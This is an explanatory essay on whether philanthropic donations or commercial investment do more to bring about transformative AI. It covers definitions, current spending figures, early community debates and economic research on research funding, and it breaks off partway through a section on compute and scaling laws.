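# Do philanthropic donations or commercial investment do more to bring about transformative AI?

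## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has been funded by government grants, gifts from foundations and wealthy people, venture capital, and the revenue of large technology firms. Whether gifts or profit-seeking investment do more to bring about very powerful AI matters to donors choosing where to give, to investors uneasy about what they are funding, and to anyone trying to predict how fast the technology will advance. Far more money comes from investment than from gifts, but "do more" has at least three meanings, and comparing the amounts answers the question for only one of them.

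*Transformative AI* is a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system can meet his more detailed definition in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment or more than half of the world's wages in 2016, at about the cost of human labour. Or it could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

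Karnofsky meant the term to be wider than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. AI that only sped up science might transform society while remaining poor at much else. The threshold is still very high, and in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most readers set it too low. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

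Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI, which is the usual one, favours investors somewhat more than his detailed one does. It requires AI to change society, so the data centres that bring AI to hundreds of millions of users are part of bringing about transformative AI, and investors pay for nearly all of them. Under most parts of the detailed definition, a capable system in a single laboratory would be enough.

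A *philanthropic donation* is money given to a university, a charity or a nonprofit laboratory with no claim on profits. The best-known example in AI is the $1 billion that OpenAI's first funders pledged to it when it was a nonprofit. *Commercial investment* is money that venture funds, shareholders or firms using their own revenue spend expecting a profit. One example is Google's purchase of the laboratory DeepMind, for $500 million according to Karnofsky. Strictly, that money went to DeepMind's owners, but Google paid for the laboratory's research from then on.

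The term *pure research* describes a kind of work, regardless of who pays for it. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the handbook that governments use to count research spending, defines basic research as work done to gain new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Statisticians also separate pure basic research, which seeks no economic benefit, from "oriented" basic research, which a firm might fund because it expects the results to be useful later. Companies can fund either kind, and donors can fund products, so evidence that pure research mattered to AI is not by itself evidence that donations did.

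Governments are a third source of funding, and they get their own column because taxpayers do not choose to give and the state does not expect a profit. Both sides tend to claim this money, though neither has a very good case. Someone arguing for donations can say that a public research grant, like a gift, carries no claim on profits. Someone arguing for investment can say that a good deal of public money reaches companies as contracts. Counting public grants as donations would make the history look far more philanthropic than it was. The separate column also matters because people have often compared industry with the state and left donors out. Karnofsky, for example, quotes an unnamed prominent AI researcher who guessed that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began in the 1950s.

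### Three readings of "do more"

The question can mean which source paid for more of the work in total, which was indispensable, or which brings transformative AI forward more per additional dollar. An invented case shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose engineers want to build a new, very cheap kind of desalination plant. Companies spend $90 million designing and building it. A government laboratory spends $9 million and discovers the membrane that makes it work. A charity spends $1 million on a test rig where any company can try out its prototypes. The plant opens in 2040.

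The companies contributed the most in total, with 90% of the money. Whether a source was indispensable depends on what would have happened without it. Without the companies, city water boards would have taken over the construction and finished in 2042. Without the charity, the companies would have had to buy a rig themselves and would have finished in 2041. Without the government laboratory, nobody would have looked for the membrane, and someone would have found it by chance in time for a plant in 2060. The government was therefore nearly indispensable.

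Suppose there were one more million dollars to spend in 2035. The companies are already spending as fast as they sensibly can, and the extra million would save them a week. The laboratory has found its membrane and has nothing more to contribute. But prototypes wait months for their turn at the test rig, and a second rig would bring the opening forward by half a year. No company has bought one, because its rivals would get most of the benefit. The *marginal dollar*, meaning one more dollar on top of what everyone is already spending, therefore does most at the charity.

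Each of the three readings has a different winner. Real cases may not divide so neatly, and the marginal answer in particular applies only at a given date. In 2020, before anyone had found the membrane, the extra million might well have done most at the laboratory.

The years in the example are *counterfactual effects*, the differences between what happened and what would have happened without each funder's money. They are 2 years for the companies, 1 for the charity and 20 for the government. These numbers are not shares of a total. If a plant needs both a membrane and a builder, and nobody else would have supplied either, then the plant would not exist if either funder had been absent. Similarly, showing that donations were necessary for AI does not prove that they did more than investment, which may have been just as necessary.

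The charity's effect is small because its rig replaced one that the companies would have bought. Economists call this *crowding out*, where money from one source replaces money that others would have spent. The government's membrane had the opposite effect, *crowding in*, because it drew in $90 million that the companies would not otherwise have spent for another two decades. A gift to AI research can crowd in money by opening a line of work that firms later take up, or crowd it out by paying for something a firm was about to do anyway.

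Investors can crowd each other out too, and people who worry about AI use this to judge which investments are acceptable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in*, advises against investing in any AI company that might plausibly be short of funds, since the money would speed up its work. An investment presumably changes much less when other investors are ready to buy. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, defends his stake by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture funds would have supplied Anthropic with an equivalent amount. A critic replied that the company would have had a harder time starting up without him and his fellow investor Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn is well placed to know, but he has an obvious interest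 in the answer, and his claim can't be tested.

### Money that is partly both

Tallinn describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, which is hard to classify as either philanthropy or commercial investment. An older case is the start-up Vicarious (2012), which was building software modelled on the computational principles of the brain and announced a $15 million funding round in August 2012. The lead investor was Good Ventures LLC, a for-profit firm that had promised all its earnings to a charitable foundation. Its founder, Moskovitz, who also co-founded Facebook, took a seat on Vicarious's board. Cari Tuna, the foundation's president, explained the interest by saying it was essential that "the right people" bring the technology into the world, a reason no ordinary venture fund would give. Founders Fund, an ordinary venture fund, joined the same round.

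A workable way to tell donations from commercial investment is to check whether the funder gets shares or other rights in return, whatever the motive. Good Ventures LLC bought shares, so its money was commercial investment, even though a charity stood to receive the profit. A donor who buys shares to gain influence over a laboratory is also an investor, though with an unusual purpose. A company's gift to a university department is a donation if the company gets no rights in return. Research that a firm pays for from revenue is commercial, even if the firm publishes every result.

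If such a donor accepts terms that no profit-seeker would have accepted, some of the money is in effect a gift, but the test does not label it as one. The problem is worse when a foundation owns a company, because one organisation may then hold both kinds of money. OpenAI, which began as a charity and now raises commercial capital, is the largest example.

### Present yearly sums

Most of the commercial money now goes on capital spending, chiefly chips and data centres. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put planned spending for the year by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft at $725 billion. That is the top of the range, since the company figures in Allmind's *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge* add up to $725 billion only at their upper ends. By the end of October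 the range was $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's running tally of company guidance. Amazon and Alphabet had raised their plans since the spring, while Microsoft had cut its own, most recently by $5 billion because of late deliveries from suppliers.

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives as much as $828 billion for five firms. The fifth is probably SpaceX, because Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports a plan of $88.1 billion for it, and adding that to $740 billion gives almost exactly $828 billion.

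| Money | Yearly sum | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald); up to $828 billion with a fifth firm (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Firm as a plan; not all of it is for AI |
| Private investment in AI companies | $109 billion (United States, 2024) | A careful count, but two years old and for one country |
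| Philanthropic giving to AI research | Perhaps a few hundred million dollars | A guess, and possibly wrong several times over |

The private-investment figure comes from the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index and is almost certainly far below the present level. Adding it to the row above would count some dollars twice, because AI companies spend much of what they raise on renting computers from the same large firms. Capital spending is also not the same as research spending, because companies will use many of the new chips to answer customers' queries and only some to train new models.

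The philanthropic figure is by far the weakest. There seems to be no full count, only the accounts of individual funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for Tallinn's giving, made grants of about $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn says that about half of his giving does not appear on its list. A handful of funders on that scale would bring the total into the hundreds of millions. But these grants go largely to making AI safe, and whether they also bring it closer is debatable. Past donations also fund AI research that a tally of AI philanthropy would probably miss, such as the work of a computer scientist paid from a university's endowment. Pledges spread over many years make the total even harder to estimate.

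None of this makes much difference to the total. Philanthropic giving would have to pass $7 billion a year to reach 1% of what four companies plan to spend on equipment and buildings. On the first reading of "do more", investment at present rates exceeds philanthropy by a factor of at least a hundred and quite possibly a thousand or more. This doesn't settle the question on the other two readings.

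### The early debate

People who expected AGI were arguing about where to put money well before any of these sums existed. In 2009 Shane Legg, who would soon co-found DeepMind, wrote a blog post criticising the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. As he understood it, the institute thought that the only safe approach was a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct design. Legg called this betting on one horse and thought it was almost certain to fail.

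Legg proposed that the institute become a parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company" (VC for venture capital), and back several promising teams. It would drop teams that made no progress and add new ones with new ideas. General safety work would continue in the background until one team made serious progress, and then the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible. The plan applied a venture fund's method of selection to a charity's purpose. In the passage that later readers shared, Legg did not say whether the backers would own shares.

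Few people at the time thought money alone would change much. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll of 21 people at an AGI conference that year, who estimated dates for several milestones, then did so again assuming $100 billion in extra funding. The dates moved by only a few years. The result deserves little weight because the sample was tiny and a typing error led some respondents to assume $1 billion instead.

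By 2012 the argument had moved to LessWrong, a web forum where many readers took the risks of AI seriously. A long post there, *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, set out options for altruists with money or time and listed "Accelerate AGI? Or not?" among the unsettled questions. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wanted safety research to move faster relative to work on capabilities, whereas Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued that AGI would be safest if it came sooner. The post suggested that people who wanted AGI sooner invest in AGI-related companies, and that people who wanted to prioritize safety research donate to the Singularity Institute or to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. It therefore assumed that investment speeds up AGI, and did not consider whether donating to pure AI research could do the same.

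One reader objected that altruists with similar aims might cancel each other out, some paying to accelerate AGI and others to ban it. He thought it would be better for both sides to fund research into which course was right. The post's author agreed, and compared the situation to two friends who each spend hours going to vote for opposing candidates. He added that owning part of an AGI company need not conflict with funding safety research if the owner uses the stake to push the company towards safety, as Legg had suggested. He knew of at least three people who appeared to be doing this.

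The Vicarious round prompted a more anxious discussion on the same forum. One participant imagined it leading to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, with a third of the money paying for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research. (At 2026 rates, the four companies in the table spend $450 million in just under five and a half hours.) Another replied that roughly 10,000 people already worked in AI-related fields, so the projects would add about 1% to the work the field had already done. He allowed that private projects might be more promising than academic ones, but it seemed implausible to him that they were a hundred times more so.

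## The case that donations to pure research do more

Companies have little reason to pay for research when most of the benefit will go to other people or arrive decades later. Donors don't need their money back, so they can pay for it. If transformative AI depends on such research, a dollar given to pure research might bring it closer than a dollar invested in a company, even though investors spend far more in total. Supporters of donations can add that published results help every later team, and that researchers will accept lower pay to work for a cause they believe in.

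The argument is mainly about the effect of an additional dollar. Most of its theory comes from economists thinking about American science policy during the Cold War, and nearly all of its statistical evidence comes from studies of government grants.

### Why companies underfund pure research

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow worked out the theory around 1960, when both had ties to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, started from the observation that such research is unpredictable, and that scientists studying one problem often solve another. When some of Louis Pasteur's chickens survived a dose of cholera that should have killed them, for instance, he dropped his original experiment to find out why. A company that paid for such research would often end up with a discovery it couldn't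 use. Nelson therefore expected basic research to come mainly from firms with many different products, because they were the most likely to have a use for the results.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information and asked how well a free market would supply it. Information is expensive to discover and cheap to copy. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth until he knows it, and then he has no reason to pay. Patents solve only part of the problem. Suppose an inventor discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let her charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But if another inventor hears of the result and tests chemically related metals, he is using her discovery too, and no patent office could work out what he owes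 her, let alone what his customers owe.

Almost all the users of basic research are other researchers. A firm could keep its findings secret, but that would slow everyone else's research. Arrow concluded that private enterprise would spend too little on research, with the largest shortfall in basic research.

Risk makes the shortfall worse. Nobody will sell an inventor insurance against failure, since an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. The only private remedy Arrow saw was for a large corporation to run many projects, each small compared with its revenue, so that the successes paid for the failures. He called this solution imperfect. Google and Microsoft can do much the same today, which is a reason to expect a smaller shortfall in AI than in an industry of small firms.

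Arrow thought that the government, or "some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to pay for the rest. Universities, governments and private individuals had always carried out most basic research, and he wanted research institutes, some funded by private philanthropy, to play a more active part. He was less sure that such funders would spend well, because they don't get the warning that a company gets when it loses money on bad research. At most, he hoped they could estimate future returns from the returns on past research.

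"Underfunding" here means spending less than would be best for society, so companies can underfund research and still spend enormous sums on it. Tabarrok (2023), in *R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much of it?*, puts annual R&D spending at $463 billion for the private sector and $138 billion for the public sector. (He calls this a ratio of about four to one, but it is nearer 3.4.) Some economists dispute the theory. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on government support for computing research, acknowledges several serious objections but sides with Nelson and Arrow.

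### How much innovators keep

An innovation's *appropriability* is the share of its total value that the innovator can keep as profit. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) gives the best-known estimate, 2.2% for the United States between 1948 and 2001.

Nordhaus compared productivity with profits across all private business outside farming, rather than adding up the profits from individual inventions. Competition passed nearly all of the gains from new technology on to customers as lower prices. If innovators had kept most of the gains, profits should have swelled as productivity rose. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that competitors then reduced that share by about 20% a year.

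An example shows how 7% turns into roughly 2%. Suppose an innovation saves society $100 million every year. The innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, and that amount falls by 20% each year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 million today and society's savings are worth $1.1 billion, so the innovator's share is 2.3%.

The 20% rate of decay is a judgement, and a slower rate would raise the answer. Nordhaus's figure also covers all productivity improvements, including many that owe nothing to formal research, so it is only weak evidence about AI laboratories. A follow-up paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), made separate estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators captured a tiny fraction of the benefits. But a few firms could keep far more than the average of about 2%. Pure research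 presumably falls below that average, since nobody can sell units of a general finding about how machines learn.

### Payoffs that come late

Investors also care about when the money comes back. If they require a return of *r* a year, a dollar due in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars to them today. At 25% a year, a plausible target for a venture fund, a dollar due in 10 years is worth about 11 cents today, and one due in 25 years is worth about 0.4 cents.

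| Required yearly return | Value today of $1 due in 10 years | Value today of $1 due in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 10% | 39 cents | 9 cents |
| 3% | 74 cents | 48 cents |

When investors can keep only a small share of an advance's value and also require a high return, the two effects multiply. Suppose $1 million of research will lead to an advance 25 years from now, and whoever pays can keep 2% of its value. An investor who requires 25% a year won't pay unless the advance is worth more than $13 billion to society. A donor who counts everyone's benefit and discounts at 3% should be willing to pay if it is worth more than $2.1 million. On these numbers, a donor could sensibly fund many projects that no venture fund would.

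The gap is smaller for other investors. An established company that requires a 10% return would pay for the same research if the advance were worth about $540 million. The 25% rate also partly compensates for the many start-ups that fail, so applying it in full to a payoff already reduced for the chance of failure counts some of that risk twice.

Tabarrok argues that company owners care more about the distant future than governments do. An owner who plans to retire soon still wants the company to have good prospects, because the buyer will pay for them. Politicians gain nothing from a discovery that pays off 20 years after the vote. He uses this to explain why governments let companies outspend them on research, even though governments can tax the whole economy and so recover much more than 2% of the value of new technology. He admits that this doesn't explain why the government spends $50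 billion on long-term basic research.

Tabarrok is probably right about politicians, but his point about owners only partly helps the case for investors. Even if they can sell the company early, the buyer discounts the future too, so a dollar due in 25 years is still worth only about 0.4 cents to people who require a 25% annual return. His comparison also leaves out donors, who don't have to please voters or find a buyer.

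One of his readers objected that much of what companies count as research and development (R&D), such as adding another blade to a razor, has little to do with advancing knowledge. If so, the $463 billion overstates how much companies spend on the kind of research at issue here.

### Ben Goertzel's $25 million

Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, described in 2010 what it was like to look for this kind of money. He had been refining a design called CogPrime since about 1996 and had just finished a 900-page book on it. He wanted a team of 33: about ten AI programmers, five people to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five to work on robotics, five to build a virtual world for the software to operate in, and the rest managers and support staff. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, and hardware and an office would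 bring the total to $5 million.

Goertzel bet that five years of this work, costing $25 million, would produce an "AGI toddler", which he could then teach and study. He thought moving the project to a cheaper country and hiring more people locally might cut the cost to $10 million.

Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford to fund the project. Many respected it and would have paid if they had been confident it would work. But he thought that if they asked an AI expert at the local university, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many considered a radical optimist, had predicted it for 2029, and Goertzel joked that investors would start to worry about it around 2025.

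In the meantime he supported OpenCog partly through commercial projects at his company, Novamente. About 40% of CogPrime existed by then. Beyond the core of the system, Novamente's needs had largely determined which parts were built, and an AGI researcher free to choose would have built others first.

The effect of Novamente's commercial work on CogPrime fits the underfunding argument well, because the money was available for applications and the research shifted towards them. The rest of the story fits less well. The rich people Goertzel met could have donated instead of investing, but they did neither. They doubted the design, and such doubts put off donors as well as investors. Goertzel also didn't mention any funder worrying that competitors would copy the results, although the code was open to everyone.

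Those doubts also look reasonable in hindsight. The leading AI systems in 2026 are very large neural networks, and none descends from CogPrime. If a donor had paid the $25 million, the most likely result would have been a more complete version of a design that the field did not adopt.

### Open results and cheaper researchers

Nelson thought that universities and public laboratories were usually better places for basic research than company laboratories, because they were much more likely to publish everything. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) argues that technology progresses fastest when many people try competing ideas, because experts nearly always disagree about the best way forward and some of them turn out to be wrong. People can try competing ideas only if they are free to use the underlying science, and a firm that owns the science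 can shut its rivals out.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) adds that inventors often combine existing ideas, so each new idea is worth more when there are already many others to combine it with. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs are surely useless, but a team that can see all twenty ideas has over four times as many pairs to try as a team that can see only ten.

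Companies publish some of their research too, however, and a donor can pay for work that stays secret. Universities also take out patents. Nelson admits that he was wrong in 1959 to assume that nobody could patent the findings of basic research. He describes a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells. The patent also covered any other antibody that could do the same, which in effect gave its holder control over a natural substance on the surface of the cells. Donors who are paying for the benefits of openness would do well to make open publication a condition of the gift.

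Nonprofit laboratories themselves offer some support for the claim that researchers will accept lower pay for a mission. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) quotes Ted Schmitt of Ai2, the nonprofit AI institute set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. He says that Ai2's more advanced AI engineers could almost certainly earn more at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but stay because they care about the work. He adds that this "only goes so far, but it does help with the cost". OpenAI's early recruitment is a more famous example.

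A donated dollar buys less research than it used to. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory with a budget of under $3 million a year, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies had hired away her staff at three or four times their pay. Researchers' pay is also a shrinking share of the cost of AI. If pay makes up 80% of a laboratory's budget and its staff accept half the market rate, a donated dollar buys about 1.7 times as much work as it would at full pay. If pay makes up only 20% and the rest goes on computers, which the laboratory buys at full price, the same pay cut buys about 1.1 times as much.

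### What studies of research funding find

Most economists who have measured the effects of research funding have studied public money, so their results are a proxy for the effects of donations. They show what happens when someone who doesn't need a profit pays for research, but governments choose projects differently from donors and give far more. Charles Hitch, a colleague of Arrow's at RAND, thought that governments were biased against risky research. If he was right, a bold donor might do better than the average public funder, though a careless one might easily do worse.

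*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, 2019) has the strongest research design. It studies the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. The NIH may give more to areas that are already promising, so comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones would be misleading. But its rules also make funding depend partly on luck. Committees that each cover a field of science rank the applications. Institutes that each cover a group of diseases then fund the best-ranked applications until their money runs out. Two equally good areas of research can therefore receive different amounts because of how their applications happened to rank against others at the same institute.

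Using these differences, Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. This is a net figure, so it already accounts for companies dropping research that the grants made unnecessary. Roughly half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, much as Nelson would have expected. Medicine may be unusually likely to show this result, since drug companies rely heavily on both university biology and patents. AI companies rely less on patents, so a similar study of AI might miss much of what grants achieve.

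Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, traced citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers to see how closely science and invention connect in general. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from the patent, and a paper cited by that paper is two steps away. About 80% of papers with at least one citation connected in this way to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper, typically two to four steps away.

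These percentages are high, but a chain of citations is weak evidence that an invention needed the paper at the end of it. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, and a long enough chain can connect almost anything. The differences between fields may be more informative. Computer science papers tend to be fewer citations away from patents than pure mathematics papers are. Companies should find it easier to see the value of research that is only a step or two from a product, so the case for donations is probably weaker for computer science than for the mathematics behind it.

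Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy. They used the budget histories of five federal agencies since the Second World War to identify large changes in research funding that had nothing to do with the state of the economy. When funding for non-defence research rose, business productivity rose too, though only after several years. They estimated a return of 150% to 300%, and later revised this to 140% to 210%. The revised figure means that one more dollar of government research capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year. They found no comparable gain from defence research, which makes the result harder to apply to AI, since military agencies paid for much of the field's early work.

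An even simpler calculation, by Benjamin Jones and Larry Summers, covers private and public research together. As Tabarrok explains it, they imagine a country stopping all R&D for one year. The country saves what it would have spent but loses that year's growth, so income is about 2% lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 2% of income forever is as bad as losing 40% of one year's income. Research costs a little under 3% of income, so each dollar spent on it returns about $14. This assumes that all growth comes from research, but Tabarrok notes that the return remains large under much weaker assumptions. The $14 is also an average, and the marginal dollar could return much less.

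None of these studies compares a dollar of gifts with a dollar of investment. A high return to research in general supports the case for commercial investment in research as well as for donations. Arnaud Dyèvre comes closer by comparing public research with private. He finds that public research has much larger *spillovers*, meaning benefits to people who didn't pay for it, as the underfunding argument predicts. But his data, too, are about government money rather than donations.

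The biochemist Terence Kealey disagrees with nearly all of this. He argues that rich countries spend more on research because they can afford to, and that public funding of civilian research crowds out enough private funding to reduce total research. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, Issues in Science and Technology's review of his work, grants that many economists would broadly accept his point about rich countries. The NIH study makes his claim about crowding out much harder to believe, at least for medicine. If he were right about AI, donations would do almost nothing to speed it up.

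### Companies that pay for basic research anyway

In 1990, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why companies fund basic research when theory says they shouldn't. According to *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, AcaWiki's summary of his article, he answered that basic research is an investment with a very long wait. Established firms that can plan far ahead may find it worthwhile, and start-ups backed by venture capital may take the risk if the potential return is large enough. Companies also do basic research by accident while working on something practical. One of Rosenberg's examples is Karl Jansky, a Bell Laboratories engineer who discovered radio waves coming from the Milky Way while tracing static on radio telephone calls.

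Rosenberg also pointed out that a company needs its own active scientists to understand what outside scientists are doing. That gives it a reason to pay for basic research even if everything its scientists discover leaks out. It may have to hire a few well-connected researchers to keep up with the work of a thousand others.

This is a good objection to the crude version of the underfunding argument, that companies do no basic research at all. It is a weaker objection to Arrow's version, that they do less than would be ideal. Bell Laboratories also belonged to a telephone monopoly, which could wait a long time for results without fear of competitors. Most of Rosenberg's firms are similarly large, secure and able to plan decades ahead. Among today's AI companies, Google probably resembles them, but a start-up that must raise more money every year can't wait decades for results.

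Nelson himself raised a different problem in later work. He came to think that very little research is done with no practical use in mind. Most modern science, including most university science, is in fields that exist to solve practical problems, and Nelson includes computer science among them. He learned this from the history of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a device that amplified signals, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley then worked out the theory that explained it and won him a Nobel prize. If AI research is like this, much of the fundamental understanding may come from attempts to build products, and a donor who avoids anything practical would miss it.

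*The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959), published the same year as his famous paper, stressed how strongly the hope of profit motivates inventors. It treated science as important mostly because it makes inventions cheaper to achieve. The two papers are more compatible than they might seem, because pure research lowers the cost of an invention and the hope of profit determines whether anyone pays it.

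Nelson eventually turned against justifying public science as a remedy for market failure. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, he called this a "disastrous way to think about the role of the state". He objected that you learn almost nothing about what universities do well by pointing out what markets do badly.

### Papers or people?

The strongest recent evidence against the standard argument is in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon, Cioaca and colleagues, 2023). The paper separately examines how established American companies responded to three products of public research money: published knowledge, people with PhDs and patented inventions. To avoid confusing cause and effect, it uses changes in agencies' research budgets that came from the politics of the congressional committees overseeing those agencies.

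Published knowledge on its own made little or no difference to what these companies did. Newly trained scientists led them to do more research, while university inventions led them to do less, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with them.

If this is right, Arrow and Nelson were too optimistic about how easily knowledge spreads. A discovery in a journal may be free to read but useless to a company that employs nobody who understands it. Arora and colleagues' work still gives donors a good reason to fund universities, but that reason is the people they train rather than the papers they publish. A grant that trains five PhD students could bring AI closer through the companies they later join, even if nobody reads their dissertations.

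The study looks at established companies, so it may miss start-ups that grew out of published research. AI could also be an exception, because its researchers often publish papers with working code that a competent engineer can try the same day. This is only a guess, and the opposite guess is also reasonable, since the very high salaries AI companies pay suggest that they can't get everything they need from reading papers.

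### When investors expect enormous profits

Nelson and Arrow had ordinary inventions in mind, but some investors may expect AGI to earn trillions of dollars. Suppose it would bring $10 trillion in profit 25 years from now. Even at a required return of 25%, that is worth $38 billion today. An investor who gave a project one chance in a thousand of building AGI first would value it at $38 million, which is more than Goertzel was asking for. People who believed in a prize of that size would still have reason to fund AGI research after discounting, but in 2010 hardly anyone with money believed in one.

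The leaking of results to competitors is harder to overcome. Suppose ten equally strong companies are all trying to build AGI, and a piece of pure research would add a percentage point to the chance that one of them succeeds. The research is worth about $380 million to the ten companies together, but if anyone can use the results, it is worth only $38 million to each. A company would pay for it alone if it cost $20 million, but not if it cost $100 million.

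So the prospect of huge profits leads companies to fund much more pure research, but not all of it. It is hard for a donor to tell which projects companies would fund anyway. A donation to the $20 million project would only save a company the expense, while the $100 million project needs a donor because no single company would fund it. Companies could also try to keep their results secret. They would then fund more research themselves, but everyone else would learn less from it.

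Arrow found that inventors of very large improvements can't capture all of the value even with perfect patents. In a hypothetical market, competing firms make a product for $60 and sell it at cost. They sell 40 units, and each $1 cut in price would sell one more. An inventor who lowers the cost to $50 can charge the firms a royalty of $10 a unit, which leaves the price at $60 and earns her $400. Society would gain $450 if everyone could use the invention free, so she captures 89% of the possible gain. If she instead lowers the cost to $10, her most profitable royalty is $45 a unit, which brings the price down to $55 and earns her $2,025. The possible gain is then $3,250, so her share falls to 62%.

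Arrow tentatively took this as a sign that markets are biased against major inventions. But the inventor's income matters more than her share for predicting who will fund AGI, because investors compare income with cost, and her income has risen fivefold. The underfunding argument still holds as a claim that investors spend less than is ideal, but not as a prediction that they will neglect AGI once they expect to get rich from it.

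There may still be neglected approaches to AGI. Arrow pointed out that early in any search nobody knows which line of research is best, so it makes sense to try many and drop the bad ones as evidence comes in. Investors competing for the same prize may instead crowd into whichever approach seems closest to success. A donor could then help the field a lot by funding the others. Most of these will fail, as CogPrime has so far, and the donor would need to judge them better than both the investors and the companies' own researchers.

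Investors can also misjudge how much of an innovation's value they will keep. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a 2004 paper by Nordhaus, suggests that part of the internet bubble of the late 1990s came from investors overestimating how much of the value of their innovations internet companies could capture. If AI investors are making the same mistake, they are paying for research that will mostly benefit competitors and customers. They are then unintentionally funding much of what donors would otherwise fund, which leaves less for donors to do.

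## The case that commercial investment does more

AI systems have become more capable largely because their developers have used more *training compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The leading developers now need more chips than any charity could buy. Investors pay for the chips because they expect a profit, and revenue from the resulting products pays for more. On this view, donors may have helped the field in its early years, but investors have done far more to bring transformative AI closer.

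Two broader claims about history support the same conclusion: that technology usually comes before the science that explains it, and that most innovation consists of many small improvements. Both would favour companies with many engineers over donors hoping for a great discovery. But the case depends mostly on whether a shortage of compute was what held AI back.

### Why compute takes so much money

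The AI pioneer Rich Sutton set out the historical evidence in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his argument that, since the 1950s, breakthroughs have come more often from simple algorithms that could use growing amounts of compute than from researchers' repeated attempts to build human knowledge into their systems by hand. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms.

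A *scaling law* is an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's errors to the resources that went into training it. Researchers at DeepMind published the most widely used version in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of text it learns from, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training takes roughly 6*ND* calculations, so a developer who wants a larger model or more training text needs more compute.

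Each improvement takes far more compute than the one before. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the avoidable part of a model's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.093. At that rate, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much. DeepMind's estimate of the exponent was larger in magnitude, and implies that halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

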